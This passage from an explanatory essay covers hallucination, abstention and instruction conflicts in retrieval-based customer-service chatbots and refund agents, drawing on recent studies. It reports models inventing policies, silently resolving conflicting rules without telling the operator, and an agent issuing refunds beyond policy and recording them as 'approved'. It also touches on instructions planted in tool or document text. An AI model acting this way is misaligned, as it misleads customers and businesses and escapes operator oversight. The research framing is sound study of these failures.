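Thakur and colleagues avoided this problem by counting abstentions only on questions that had no available answer. They tested 27 models in 40 configurations, since some models can run with or without extended reasoning. On these questions, the models admitted that they lacked the answer an average of 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% with it. Passages therefore helped models recognize when they lacked an answer, contrary to what the older figures suggest. Even with retrieval, the models responded to more than two fifths of these questions with an unsupported claim.

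One question asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, which the older pages did not cover. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Qwen3 32B wrongly said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would give no protection. When given no passages, Llama 3.3 70B made up a value of 8 points, when the true value is 4. The shop's chatbot could likewise invent a longer returns period, or wrongly tell a loyalty member that no special rule for members exists.

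Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date had a statistically significant relationship with how often a model correctly declined to answer. Upgrading a shop's chatbot to a new model therefore may not fix the problem. Cost limited which models Thakur and colleagues could test, and the most expensive ones may behave differently.

The details in a question can make it harder for a model to abstain. Each Minecraft question began with a short story about a player, and for 71.3% of the unanswerable ones the search returned a passage that related to the story but lacked the fact needed to answer. Removing the stories improved abstention in all ten models tested this way. When a customer explains that the coat was a birthday present for a sister who already had one, the search will likewise return passages about gifts, duplicate orders and coats, and the model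 may build an answer from them.

Allowing the models up to two more rounds of retrieval reduced correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after searching further it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment does not show whether the extra searches or just the extra text caused the decline.

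Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a way to measure how much harm a passage of this kind can do. They gave a model a question q and a passage p without the answer, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not help. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

They then gave seven open models the correct passage and a distracting one. With the correct passage alone, the models answered 78.5% to 84.1% of the questions correctly. Adding a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered their accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points, while adding one with an effect below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

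Even a passage that denies a false claim can mislead a model. In one test, Falcon-3-3B, a small model, had to name the film that featured the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distracting passage mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The shop should therefore be wary of publishing a sentence like "Contrary to rumor, we do not offer 90-day returns."

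Better search does not solve this problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages near the top of the results were the most distracting, and that re-ranking made the top results even more distracting. This is presumably because an irrelevant passage that a good search engine ranks highly looks a lot like an answer. Thakur and colleagues found that combining re-ranking with automatic query rewriting made all 12 models they tested less likely to decline to answer when they should. Both techniques may still be worth using to find answers, but a shop should test how they affect the chatbot's responses to questions its documents do not answer.

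### What the model adds from its training

A model can also fill a gap in the retrieved passages with something it learned in training. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. Some of these answers were lucky, since a guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases, the model had learned the answer or a missing step in training.

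A chatbot's guesses are riskier when they concern its company's rules. In 2025, the support bot for the code editor Cursor invented a plausible rule about using one subscription on several devices.

A shop can test for this behavior by asking questions whose answers are verifiably absent from its documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls these questions knowledge-gap canaries. A system that should answer only from those documents has to decline them. The researchers penalize any other reply, even a true one, because a system that answers from memory when it happens to be right will also do so when it is wrong. For the clothing shop, a canary might be "Do you match competitors' prices?" if none of its pages mentions price matching.

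The mathematics of training gives a reason to expect invented answers. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also sort them, by accepting those above a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it must also write false statements. Leaving out some terms that are usually small, they prove that

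rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

Sorting is hardest when facts follow no pattern. Nobody can deduce one person's birthday from other people's, for example. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the result implies that a model that has had only its initial training will invent at least a fifth of birthdays. A small shop's returns period is a similar fact, so when the search fails to supply it, the model can do little more than guess.

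Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know the answer if the usual tests did not reward guessing. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit. Telling a model to answer only when certain doesn't reliably stop it from guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

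The incentive argument is convincing, but it rests on a proof and a survey of tests. Researchers could test it more directly by changing how they score a model during training and measuring whether it guesses less. The closest they have come is training models specifically to abstain. Those models do abstain more, but with considerable drawbacks.

### Keeping exceptions with their rules

The shop can prevent some of these failures by rewriting its pages. It could combine its separate rules into one sentence, so that a search finds them together: "You have 30 days to return an item, or 45 days if you are a loyalty member and did not buy it in the sale." The shop could also add "for loyalty members only" to every passage that needs it.

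An organisation with thousands of pages will need software that splits documents in sensible places. *Chunking German Legal Code* compared ways of splitting the German Civil Code and found that retrieving whole sections or subsections worked best. Fixed-length pieces routinely separated conditions from their consequences. The comparison somewhat favours whole sections, because its answer key also consisted of sections. Company documents often lack the Code's neatly numbered sections. *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a language model to read policy documents in windows of 6,000 characters and find natural breaks.

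Another option is to label each passage with its place in the document. *StrucChunk* adds a line such as "CPC 1908 > Order VIII > Rule 1", which distinguishes that rule from Rule 1 in every other Order. The shop could label its passage "Loyalty scheme > Returns > Members only". Such labels matter less for short, self-contained sections. Ordinary splitting put the right passage in the top five 84.5% of the time on simple questions about short sections.

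*RAGSmith* warns that making passages very long dilutes their relevance. A passage that covers returns, delivery and gift cards resembles a question about returns less closely than a passage about returns alone.

### Filtering by customer class

The shop knows which customers are loyalty members, so its software can choose which rules apply instead of leaving that to the model. The shop can tag each passage with the customers it covers, and the software can remove passages that don't cover the current customer before the search. For a non-member, this would exclude both the members' help page and the loyalty terms from the table above. The model would then receive the postal instructions and the 30-day policy, and could correctly refuse the return.

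If the customer has not logged in, the software cannot apply the filter. The chatbot should then either ask whether the customer is a member of the loyalty scheme or give both answers. The shop would have to change its system prompt to allow this.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Huwiler and colleagues improved accuracy by restricting a search to one version of a document, and a customer filter works in much the same way. Published tests often leave out conflicts of scope like the coat question, where two documents are true for different groups. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built a set of company questions with outdated, false and irrelevant documents but excluded conflicts of scope.

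The filter depends on correct tags. If someone marks the sale exception as a rule for non-members, members will never see it. If a page has no tag, the software must either show it to everyone or hide it from everyone. Tagging is a small job for a shop with three returns rules, but it would be much harder for an insurer with hundreds of plans.

### Testing whether the evidence suffices

Before the model replies, a separate check can decide whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about whether passages were sufficient 93% of the time when given one worked example, and 87% of the time without one.

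A 93% accurate check is useful, but it also blocks some questions the chatbot could answer. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 questions, its search finds sufficient passages for 900 of them, and the check is wrong 7% of the time whether or not the passages are sufficient. It would stop 93 of the 100 questions without sufficient passages, but it would also block 63 of the other 900. The shop would have to send the customers who asked those 63 questions to a person.

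Joren and colleagues advise against having a model abstain every time the check finds its passages insufficient, because models often answer correctly anyway. They combined the check with the model's own estimate of its confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2 to 10%. Their advice makes sense for general knowledge, but a shop has less reason to follow it, because a chatbot that describes the returns policy correctly without drawing on the policy itself has only guessed right.

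In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested four methods that try to detect missing evidence from a finished answer. They used questions about fabricated news so that models could not rely on memory. The methods ranked passages sufficient to answer the question above insufficient ones only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They conclude that a system should look for gaps before it generates an answer, which also saves the computation needed to write one.

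Li and colleagues use a cheap test of this sort. They ask a model whether a document contains enough information to answer the question, and calculate

q = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from the probabilities it gives to the two replies. This requires only one quick pass per document. But it judges each document separately, so the members' help page could score highly for the coat question even though the answer also depends on the customer's status. A check for the shop would have to consider all the passages together and ask what else the answer depends on.

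Rashtchian and Juan describe a similar system. One component compares the request with the retrieved text and a rough draft of the answer, identifies what is missing and starts a new search for it. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system then searches for words such as "rashes". It answered 90.1% of 824 difficult questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four collections of documents.

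That is a strong result for questions that have answers, but it doesn't show how the system behaves when no answer exists. In the Minecraft test, repeated searching made models worse on such questions. Searching the shop's policies won't reveal whether this customer is a member, so the check needs a way to stop searching and ask the customer.

In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) distinguish missing evidence from evidence that also contains something misleading. A small classifier first rejects sets of passages that appear to contradict each other, and a larger model then answers or abstains. The system improved accuracy by up to 69.4 percentage points over standard models and ran up to twice as fast as another system that can abstain. However, the classifier might well reject the 30-day and 45-day rules together, because they seem contradictory unless one notices that they apply to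 different people.

### Prompting and training for abstention

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to abstain when it lacks the information. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models with 1,000 questions from two public collections. When the passages did not contain the answer, the models attempted at most 3% of the questions. For questions where the method worked, Setiawan also replaced the correct name or number in one passage with a plausible false one. The models answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

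Under the instruction, the model must judge whether it has enough information, and a passage with a clear but wrong answer appears to provide it. The 45-day rule is true, unlike the altered passages, but it also looks like a complete answer when the model has no information about who is asking. The shop should still replace "Always give a definite answer" with permission to decline to answer. This would probably help when a passage is missing, but much less when the model has a rule meant for a different customer.

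Setiawan also tried comparing the model's answers with and without the passages, and abstaining if they disagreed. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. The method is poorly suited to a shop's chatbot, because the model's answers about the shop's rules are unreliable without the passages.

Training a model to abstain has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small 2024 model, on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 whose passages were insufficient. On a test that required combining several facts, the trained model abstained on 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

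Later training methods have made models abstain much more often. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small Qwen model trained to abstain. It correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. At that rate, the chatbot would decline about 508 of the shop's 900 answerable questions. The other two abstention-trained models in the study also declined more unanswerable questions but attempted fewer answerable ones, and none of the three clearly outperformed equally cautious ordinary models.

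Training can also make a model less suitable for use as a company chatbot. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on questions with highly distracting passages, which improved their accuracy. The improvement came mostly from questions whose passages lacked the answer, where the models had to rely on memory. On one set of such questions, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 35.0%. Answering from memory helps on a general-knowledge test, but a shop does not want its chatbot to get better at answering without the policy.

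The shop can measure this trade-off on its own system before customers use it. It could test the chatbot on a mix of canaries and questions that its documents answer, including pairs of questions that differ only in whether the customer is a loyalty member. After each change to the prompt, search or model, it would count the unsupported promises the chatbot made and the answerable questions it declined. The shop then has to decide how many extra calls to staff are worth one fewer false promise.

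## Instructions that contradict each other

A shop's chatbot can make a false promise even when it has the right passages, because of an instruction conflict, where the model can't follow two of its instructions at once. For example, it can't follow both "Answer only from the documents" and "Always give a definite answer" when the documents don't settle the customer's question.

Researchers who design tests use a strict version of this idea. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) asks a language model for rules so opposed that following any one of them breaks all the others. The shop's two rules conflict on only a few questions, so whoever wrote them could easily have missed the problem. Companies can create many such conflicts by accident, though people also create them on purpose to manipulate chatbots.

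### Four places where conflicts arise

| Where the conflict lies | One instruction | Another instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the system prompt | "Answer only from the documents." | "Always give a definite answer." |
| Between the system prompt and retrieved text | "Tell customers they have 60 days to return an item." | "Customers have 30 days to return an item." |
| Between the system prompt and the customer | "Explain the conditions that apply to a return." | "Just tell me yes or no." |
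| Between teams, or between models | "Never confirm a return before staff have seen the item." | "Resolve every request in a single reply." |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives an example of a system prompt with contradictory rules, written for an invented assistant that books medical appointments. One line forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, but a later line requires the assistant to assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. OpenAI warns that such contradictions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because GPT-5 spends effort trying to reconcile the instructions instead of picking one at random.

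A system prompt can conflict with retrieved text when someone writes the returns period into the prompt and forgets to update it. Deleting every old page would not fix this, because the system prompt is not one of the documents the chatbot searches. Retrieved text can also contain instructions meant for someone else, such as "Offer a refund if the customer is upset" in a staff handbook. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) point out in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* that whether a text counts as an instruction depends on the task. In their example, an email asking for a product's release date is only information if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it is a request to act on if the user wants the model to answer the emails.

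Customers often want an answer in a different format from the one the company requires. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) regard such conflicts as common and benign, such as when a system prompt requires a data format and the user asks for plain text. A customer who writes "Just tell me yes or no" is probably only in a hurry. But if the model answers that way, it will leave out the condition about loyalty membership.

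Large organisations add another source of conflict, because several people write the instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's developer, the company building the application and the user each contribute rules without fully seeing the others'. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) reports a contradiction in the 1,490-line system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. One part told the model to "ALWAYS use" a task-list tool, while the parts about saving and submitting code told it to "NEVER use" that tool. Mason infers that different teams wrote these parts, or that one team wrote them at different times, which is plausible but cannot be proved from the prompt's text.

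Some systems also divide a conversation between several models. Suppose one model sorts incoming messages and sends the next model a note reading "Customer has a coat to return. Confirm the return." The second model's system prompt requires it to check the purchase date before confirming anything, so it has two conflicting instructions. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that teams of models kept to their assigned roles less well when instructions conflicted, even though their general ability was intact. The researchers traced this to a small part of each model and retrained only that part, which in one setup raised accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.6%. That result is encouraging, but answering exam questions is quite different from customer service.

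### What the conflict does to the reply

Suppose the shop has removed every trace of the 60-day rule, and the model receives both the 30-day policy and the 45-day rule for members. It still doesn't know whether the customer who bought a coat 40 days ago is a member. It could respond in at least five ways:

| How the model handles the conflict | Reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the documents and stops there | "I can't tell whether you can return it." | True, but little help |
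| Gives a definite answer, assuming membership | "Yes, you can still return it." | False for a non-member |
| Gives a definite answer, assuming no membership | "No, the 30-day limit has passed." | False for a member |
| States the condition | "Yes if you are a loyalty member, otherwise no." | True for everyone |
| Asks for the missing fact | "Are you a loyalty member?" | Leads to a correct answer |

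The conditional reply arguably obeys both rules, depending on what "definite" means. The manager who wrote that line may have wanted to rule out vague answers or to require a yes or a no. Under the first meaning, the rules don't conflict over the coat, so the shop could remove the apparent conflict just by saying what it meant.

If a customer has cut the label out of a coat and no page mentions labels, the model can only admit that it has no answer or make up a rule. Common tests that reward guessing may make the model more likely to invent one.

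Models seldom mention that their instructions conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on requests that contradicted themselves, such as one for an email of exactly five sentences and at least ten. When a request contained one or two contradictions, GPT-4o replied without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned it most often, but still only 45% of the time. In 36% of cases it asked the user to clarify, and in the other 9% it explained the conflict and chose a resolution itself.

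Those users had written the contradictory requests, so they could have resolved them. A shop's customer normally cannot see the system prompt and has no authority to decide which of its rules matters more. The customer can supply a fact, such as whether they are a member, but only the shop can fix the rules. If the model resolves the conflict without mentioning it, the shop may not discover the problem until a customer brings in a coat.

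### Which instruction prevails

Developers handle conflicts between sources of instructions with an instruction hierarchy, a rule for which source prevails. Usually the system prompt ranks above the user, and the user above retrieved text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, calls its version the chain of command.

Language models have to learn this ranking because they otherwise tend to treat all the text they receive alike. Developers typically create artificial conflicts and train the model to favor the higher-ranking instruction. For *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) assembled 7,192 tasks with system prompts, choosing prompts for which simple software could check whether a response complied. Another model then rewrote half of the user requests to conflict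 with the system prompts. For example, where one system prompt required at least eight highlighted sections, the model changed the user's request to one for no special formatting.

During training, the model wrote out its reasoning about how the two instructions related, then answered. It received a reward if the answer passed the check on the system prompt's rule. When the researchers gave rewards at random instead, performance on hierarchy conflicts did not improve, so the gains came from rewarding answers that passed the check, not merely from extra training.

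They also tried adding a note to the prompt that told the model to think about how the system and user prompts relate. The note ended, "If there is a conflict, the system prompt takes precedence." The table gives scores on the conflict questions of IHEval, a public test of the hierarchy. All the models could reason before answering.

| Model | No note | With the note | With the note and training |
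|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

The note had almost no effect on the two weakest models but added 20 points for the strongest. Training then added only another 1.5 points for that model. A company with a capable model may therefore get most of the benefit from a note of a couple of sentences, without any training.

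### Why rank cannot settle a tie

Even a perfectly trained model could not use the hierarchy to choose between the shop's two rules. Kariyappa and Suh define the instructions that a model should follow as

active instructions = all instructions − those that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction

If the customer asks for a bare yes or no and the system prompt requires the chatbot to state the conditions, the formula removes the customer's request, because the system prompt outranks it. But the formula keeps both "Answer only from the documents" and "Always give a definite answer", because both are in the system prompt and neither outranks the other. When the documents don't contain the answer, every possible reply breaks one of these two instructions.

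Yang and colleagues turn the hierarchy into a scoring problem, which has the same gap. Their software gives each instruction a weight

w = B^(K − A)

where A is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user and 2 for tools, documents and earlier conversation, K is the number of levels, and B is a large number. It then selects the set of mutually compatible instructions with the highest total weight. With B at 10 and K at 3, a system rule is worth 1,000 points, a customer's request 100 and an instruction in a document 10. The shop's two rules are worth 1,000 each, so the software has no reason to prefer either.

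Now suppose the customer adds "Just tell me yes or no." This request is compatible with the rule about definite answers, so that set rises to 1,100 points. It is incompatible with the rule about documents when the documents don't settle the question, so that set stays at 1,000. The request breaks the tie in favor of a guess, although no customer instruction could have overridden either rule alone.

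The software would probably never reach that point. It looks for contradictions by comparing the wording of instructions in pairs, and the shop's two rules don't contradict each other as worded. Yang and colleagues exclude conflicts within one level because they consider them relatively rare in real use. The contradictions in Claude Code's prompt give some reason to doubt that such conflicts are rare in long system prompts, but nobody seems to have counted them in ordinary companies' prompts.

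The hierarchy can also give priority to the wrong text. If the system prompt still contains the 60-day period and the search returns the current 30-day policy, a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will promise 60 days.

### How reliably models follow the ranking

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When the conflicting instruction was in text returned by a tool, such as an email or a web page, they resisted it 69.6% of the time. They handled similar tasks without a conflict correctly in 96.6% and 98.3% of cases, respectively, so a general inability to do the tasks explains few of the failures.

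Retrieved passages reach the model in much the same way as text from a tool, so the lower figure is more relevant to handbook pages and other documents that contain instructions. A model that scores well on conflicts with users may not do as well on conflicts with documents. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on conflicts with users but 61.2% on conflicts with tool text, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%. Overall scores varied widely by model, from 32.9% to 97.8%.

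Models handle conflicting instructions less well in long conversations. Kariyappa and Suh studied 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and capital letters, with zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between the system prompt and the user's conflicting request. They tested three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and used this working to find where each failure occurred. A model might overlook the relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or reach the right decision and then write a reply that ignores it.

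Failures generally rose with the length of the conversation, and their causes changed. With no exchanges in between, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed by ranking the instructions wrongly. In longer conversations, it increasingly overlooked the system prompt's rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on a separate set of safety conflicts were different. It mostly made the right decision in its reasoning but didn't carry it out. A shop's chatbot that failed this way might note in its reasoning that the customer's membership is unconfirmed and then write "Yes, you can return it."

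In a smaller experiment, the system prompt required Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked for the previous answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. But when the researchers asked it separately whether the user's message conflicted with the system prompt, it was almost always right, so it could still recognize the rule even when it no longer applied it. A customer who has already asked about sizes, colors and delivery may therefore get a less careful answer about returns than one who asks about returns first.

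Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see how much each of two conflicting instructions pushed it towards the first word of its reply. When the system prompt conflicted with the user, the instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of prompts, and the system prompt had the positive influence in only 10.9% of those cases. Zeng also put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a majority, with phrases such as "over 90% of professionals". Opposing pushes then occurred in 16.4% of prompts, and the majority's instruction prevailed in 71.7% of them. (The caption presents all these figures as shares of all prompts, but that is arithmetically impossible for the last one.)

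This result covers only one small model and the first word of its replies. But a customer could easily write "every other shop takes coats back after 40 days", which has the form of an appeal to the majority.

### From formatting rules to promises

Most of these tests use formatting rules, because a program can check those more easily than it can check a promise. The tests also tend to use instructions that contradict each other outright, whereas the shop's rules conflict only for certain questions.

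McCauley and colleagues' results suggest that formatting scores are a poor guide to accuracy. When tool text contained conflicting instructions, MiniMax M2.5 followed the required format 16.2% of the time but reported the information faithfully 68.7% of the time. The averages across all the models were 49.8% and 66.7%. A company that judged its chatbot by formatting tests would probably underrate this model and, whatever the score, would learn little about whether the chatbot's promises were true.

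One of their tests is closer to the coat example. The system prompt required the model to include certain details from a record, while the user's request pushed it to leave them out. The models included the details 68.7% of the time. A detail like "for loyalty members only" might be left out when a customer asks for a short answer.

Company policies also contain steps that a formatting test doesn't cover. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes them as conditions that a model must verify, offer and confirm before it acts, and argues that putting them in a system prompt doesn't ensure that the model follows them.

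The most direct evidence comes from *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on 40 return requests that depended on unclear wording in Amazon's policy, such as the requirement that an item be in "unused condition". It combined each request with ten simulated customers, making 400 scenarios. The models could choose outcomes such as a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal or a transfer to a person. All four chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each chose a different one in 13.3%.

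The 4.2% figure sounds worse than it is because it requires four models to agree. When the researchers ran the same model more than once, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, with pairs of runs agreeing 69.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B the least, at 28.6%. Agreement between two runs is not directly comparable with agreement among four models, though. People who read the tasks and the policy also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. The experiment therefore measures the vagueness of the policy as much as any weakness in the models. In either case, a company still has to honor or withdraw whatever its chatbot offered.

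The researchers also varied the personality they gave the customer service model. In all four models, "very helpful" agents refused fewer requests than "direct" ones. The association was modest, and the scenarios had no single correct outcome, so the extra approvals were not necessarily mistakes. But a manager who adds "Be very helpful" to a system prompt, presumably to change the chatbot's manners, may also change how often it agrees to a return.

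Contradictory wording is different from vague wording, and direct tests of how often contradictory company rules produce false promises are hard to find. Models probably resolve such conflicts inconsistently and often fail to mention them, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how often this produces false promises.

### Stating priorities

When two rules have equal rank, the obvious fix is to state which one takes priority. OpenAI does this in its appointment example. The original prompt required the assistant always to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but also to direct urgent cases to emergency services immediately. OpenAI corrected it by adding that the assistant should skip the lookup in an emergency. Similarly, the shop could write, "Give a definite answer if the documents settle the question. If they do not, say so."

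Firmer wording also helps when a customer's instructions conflict with the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues found that average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt reinforced its rule, for example by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. This result supports the idea that models respond to explicit priorities. But like the note tested by Zheng and colleagues, it concerns the system prompt's priority over the user, so we can only guess whether the gain would be as large when two rules in the same prompt conflict.

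A fixed reminder after the customer's message can help too. Kariyappa and Suh found that it sharply reduced failures on formatting rules in long conversations. But on safety conflicts, the generic reminder could make Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse. They got better results by having the model check for a conflict while it prepared its answer, then warning it about the specific problem. This increased the median response time by 17% on requests without a conflict.

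### Using fewer rules

A short prompt is less likely to contradict itself. Mason found 13 places where Claude Code's prompt repeated a rule in slightly different words. These copies were still consistent, but they would conflict if someone changed the rule in one and forgot the rest. The shop should therefore state its returns period only in the policy document, not in the system prompt.

Mason also cites research in which instruction files written by language models lowered programming agents' success rate and raised costs by 20–23%. The general point, that unnecessary requirements make a task harder, probably applies to a chatbot that handles returns, though the numbers may not.

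Instructions that helped an older model can be unnecessary or harmful with a newer one. According to OpenAI, the makers of the code editor Cursor had told earlier models to be thorough when gathering information. GPT-5 was already thorough, and the same instruction made it search repeatedly on small tasks. OpenAI's *prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 likewise advises developers to revisit lines such as "be concise", because the newer model is more concise by default. If the shop added "Always give a definite answer" to stop an older model from hedging, it should check whether the current model still needs that line.

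If the shop deleted "Answer only from the documents" instead, the conflict would also end, but the chatbot would still have to give definite answers and no rule would require them to be correct.

### Checking for conflicts before release

A company can test its system prompt before releasing it, much as software developers test their code. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each with its topic and whether it required or prohibited something. Mason then compared only blocks that covered the same topic, which reduced the number of comparisons from about 15,680 to between 100 and 200. Mason found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions, and judges that a simple program could have detected 20 of the 21.

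A looser search cost only 27 cents in billed usage. Several models in turn read the system prompts of three programming assistants and noted anything odd, producing 152 findings. It is unclear how many of these were real problems, because Mason recorded no human verdicts on them. A contradiction in a prompt may also never cause a wrong answer, and the study did not run the assistants to check.

Models are much better at finding conflicts when that is their only task. He et al. measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of real conflicts that a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3%, even though Claude pointed out conflicts less than half the time when it was answering the request. The shop should therefore have a model review the prompt as a separate task rather than rely on the chatbot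 to report conflicts.

The review might still miss the shop's main problem. He and colleagues found that conflicts between different types of rule were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 92.7% on conflicts within one type and 74.6% on conflicts across types. The shop's rules also differ in type, since one limits the chatbot's sources and the other governs how it answers. It would be better to ask the reviewer for customer questions for which nobody could follow both rules. The shop could then ask the chatbot each question several times, since a single good answer may be luck. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about how well such instructions control a model, which is another reason to test the replies as well as the wording.

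### Defining a fallback

Even if the instructions specify which rule gives way, the model still has to decide what to do next unless they also include a fallback. In the coat example, the fallback is to ask about membership. In the missing label example, it is to say that the policy doesn't cover the point and offer to pass the question to staff.

Borkakoty and colleagues provide some support for filling such gaps in advance. When they gave the models a definite rule for each ambiguity in Amazon's policy, adherence, as scored by another language model, rose by only 0.26 on a five-point scale. They also found that conversations ending in a transfer to a person stayed at or near the top for adherence, while those ending in a refund drifted further from the policy as they went on.

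The shop should describe what the fallback must achieve without requiring exact words, because a script gives the model another instruction to get wrong. When McCauley and colleagues added a scripted refusal to the reinforced system prompts, average compliance fell from 93.2% to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. The drop doesn't prove that the models broke the original rule more often, since some replies may have obeyed it and failed only because they lacked the scripted refusal.

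A repaired system prompt for the shop might read: "You are the shop's customer assistant. Answer questions about our policies only from the documents. If the answer depends on a fact about the customer, ask for it. If the documents do not contain the answer, say so and offer to pass the question to our staff. Otherwise, answer plainly." The last sentence still discourages vague answers, which is probably what the manager wanted from "Always give a definite answer". The new prompt won't protect the shop against a misleading passage that appears to settle the question, and it works only if staff follow up on the questions passed to them.

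## Agents that act on a mistaken policy

So far the shop's chatbot can only write. If it wrongly tells a customer that a coat bought 40 days ago can be returned, the shop can still refuse the coat at the counter, though the customer will argue. An agent is a language model that can also act through software tools, for example by issuing a refund, changing an account or applying a discount. If an agent gets the policy wrong, it may issue the refund before anyone at the shop reads the conversation.

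To issue a refund, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives details such as the order number and the amount. Ordinary software then carries out the request and moves the money. Unless someone has programmed that software to check the returns policy, it will pay out on any request with a valid order number and a plausible amount.

### How one wrong limit becomes two refunds

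Suppose the shop gives its agent tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and writing notes on a customer's account. The coat cost $120, and the customer is not a loyalty member. The search returns the members' help page, and the agent applies the page's 45-day limit without checking whether the customer is a member.

| Step | What the agent does | What the shop's records show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
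| 1 | Looks up the order | Coat, $120, bought 40 days ago |
| 2 | Finds the 45-day limit and applies it | No change |
| 3 | Tells the customer the return is fine and issues the refund | $120 refunded |
| 4 | Adds a note to the account | "Return within policy, approved" |
| 5 | Next day, handles a request to return a scarf from the same order | A second refund, based on the note |

The agent misreads the policy only in step 2. Each later step is reasonable given the ones before it, which makes the mistake hard to spot. By step 5 the agent has no obvious reason to search the policy again, because the shop's records describe the return as approved. An employee who opened the account would probably read the note the same way.

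A company can write a rule against relying on earlier entries. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), an invented bank's procedures require an agent correcting a customer's card rewards to ignore the expected amount in the dispute record and work out the rate and eligibility itself.

### A test that checks the bank's records

τ-Knowledge (the first character is the Greek letter tau) tests whether agents can find a company's rules and act on them correctly. The invented bank has 698 documents, with about 195,000 tokens of text in total. They cover 21 categories of product and include internal procedures as well as pages for customers. Language models wrote most of the text from a structured list of products and rules, and people refined it.

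The 97 tasks resemble ordinary requests to a bank, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a payment. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the longest requires 33 calls. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find the right page before it can, for example, close an account. Another language model plays the customer and reveals facts as the conversation goes on. A customer who has just had three debit cards frozen might mention finding one of them in a jacket pocket.

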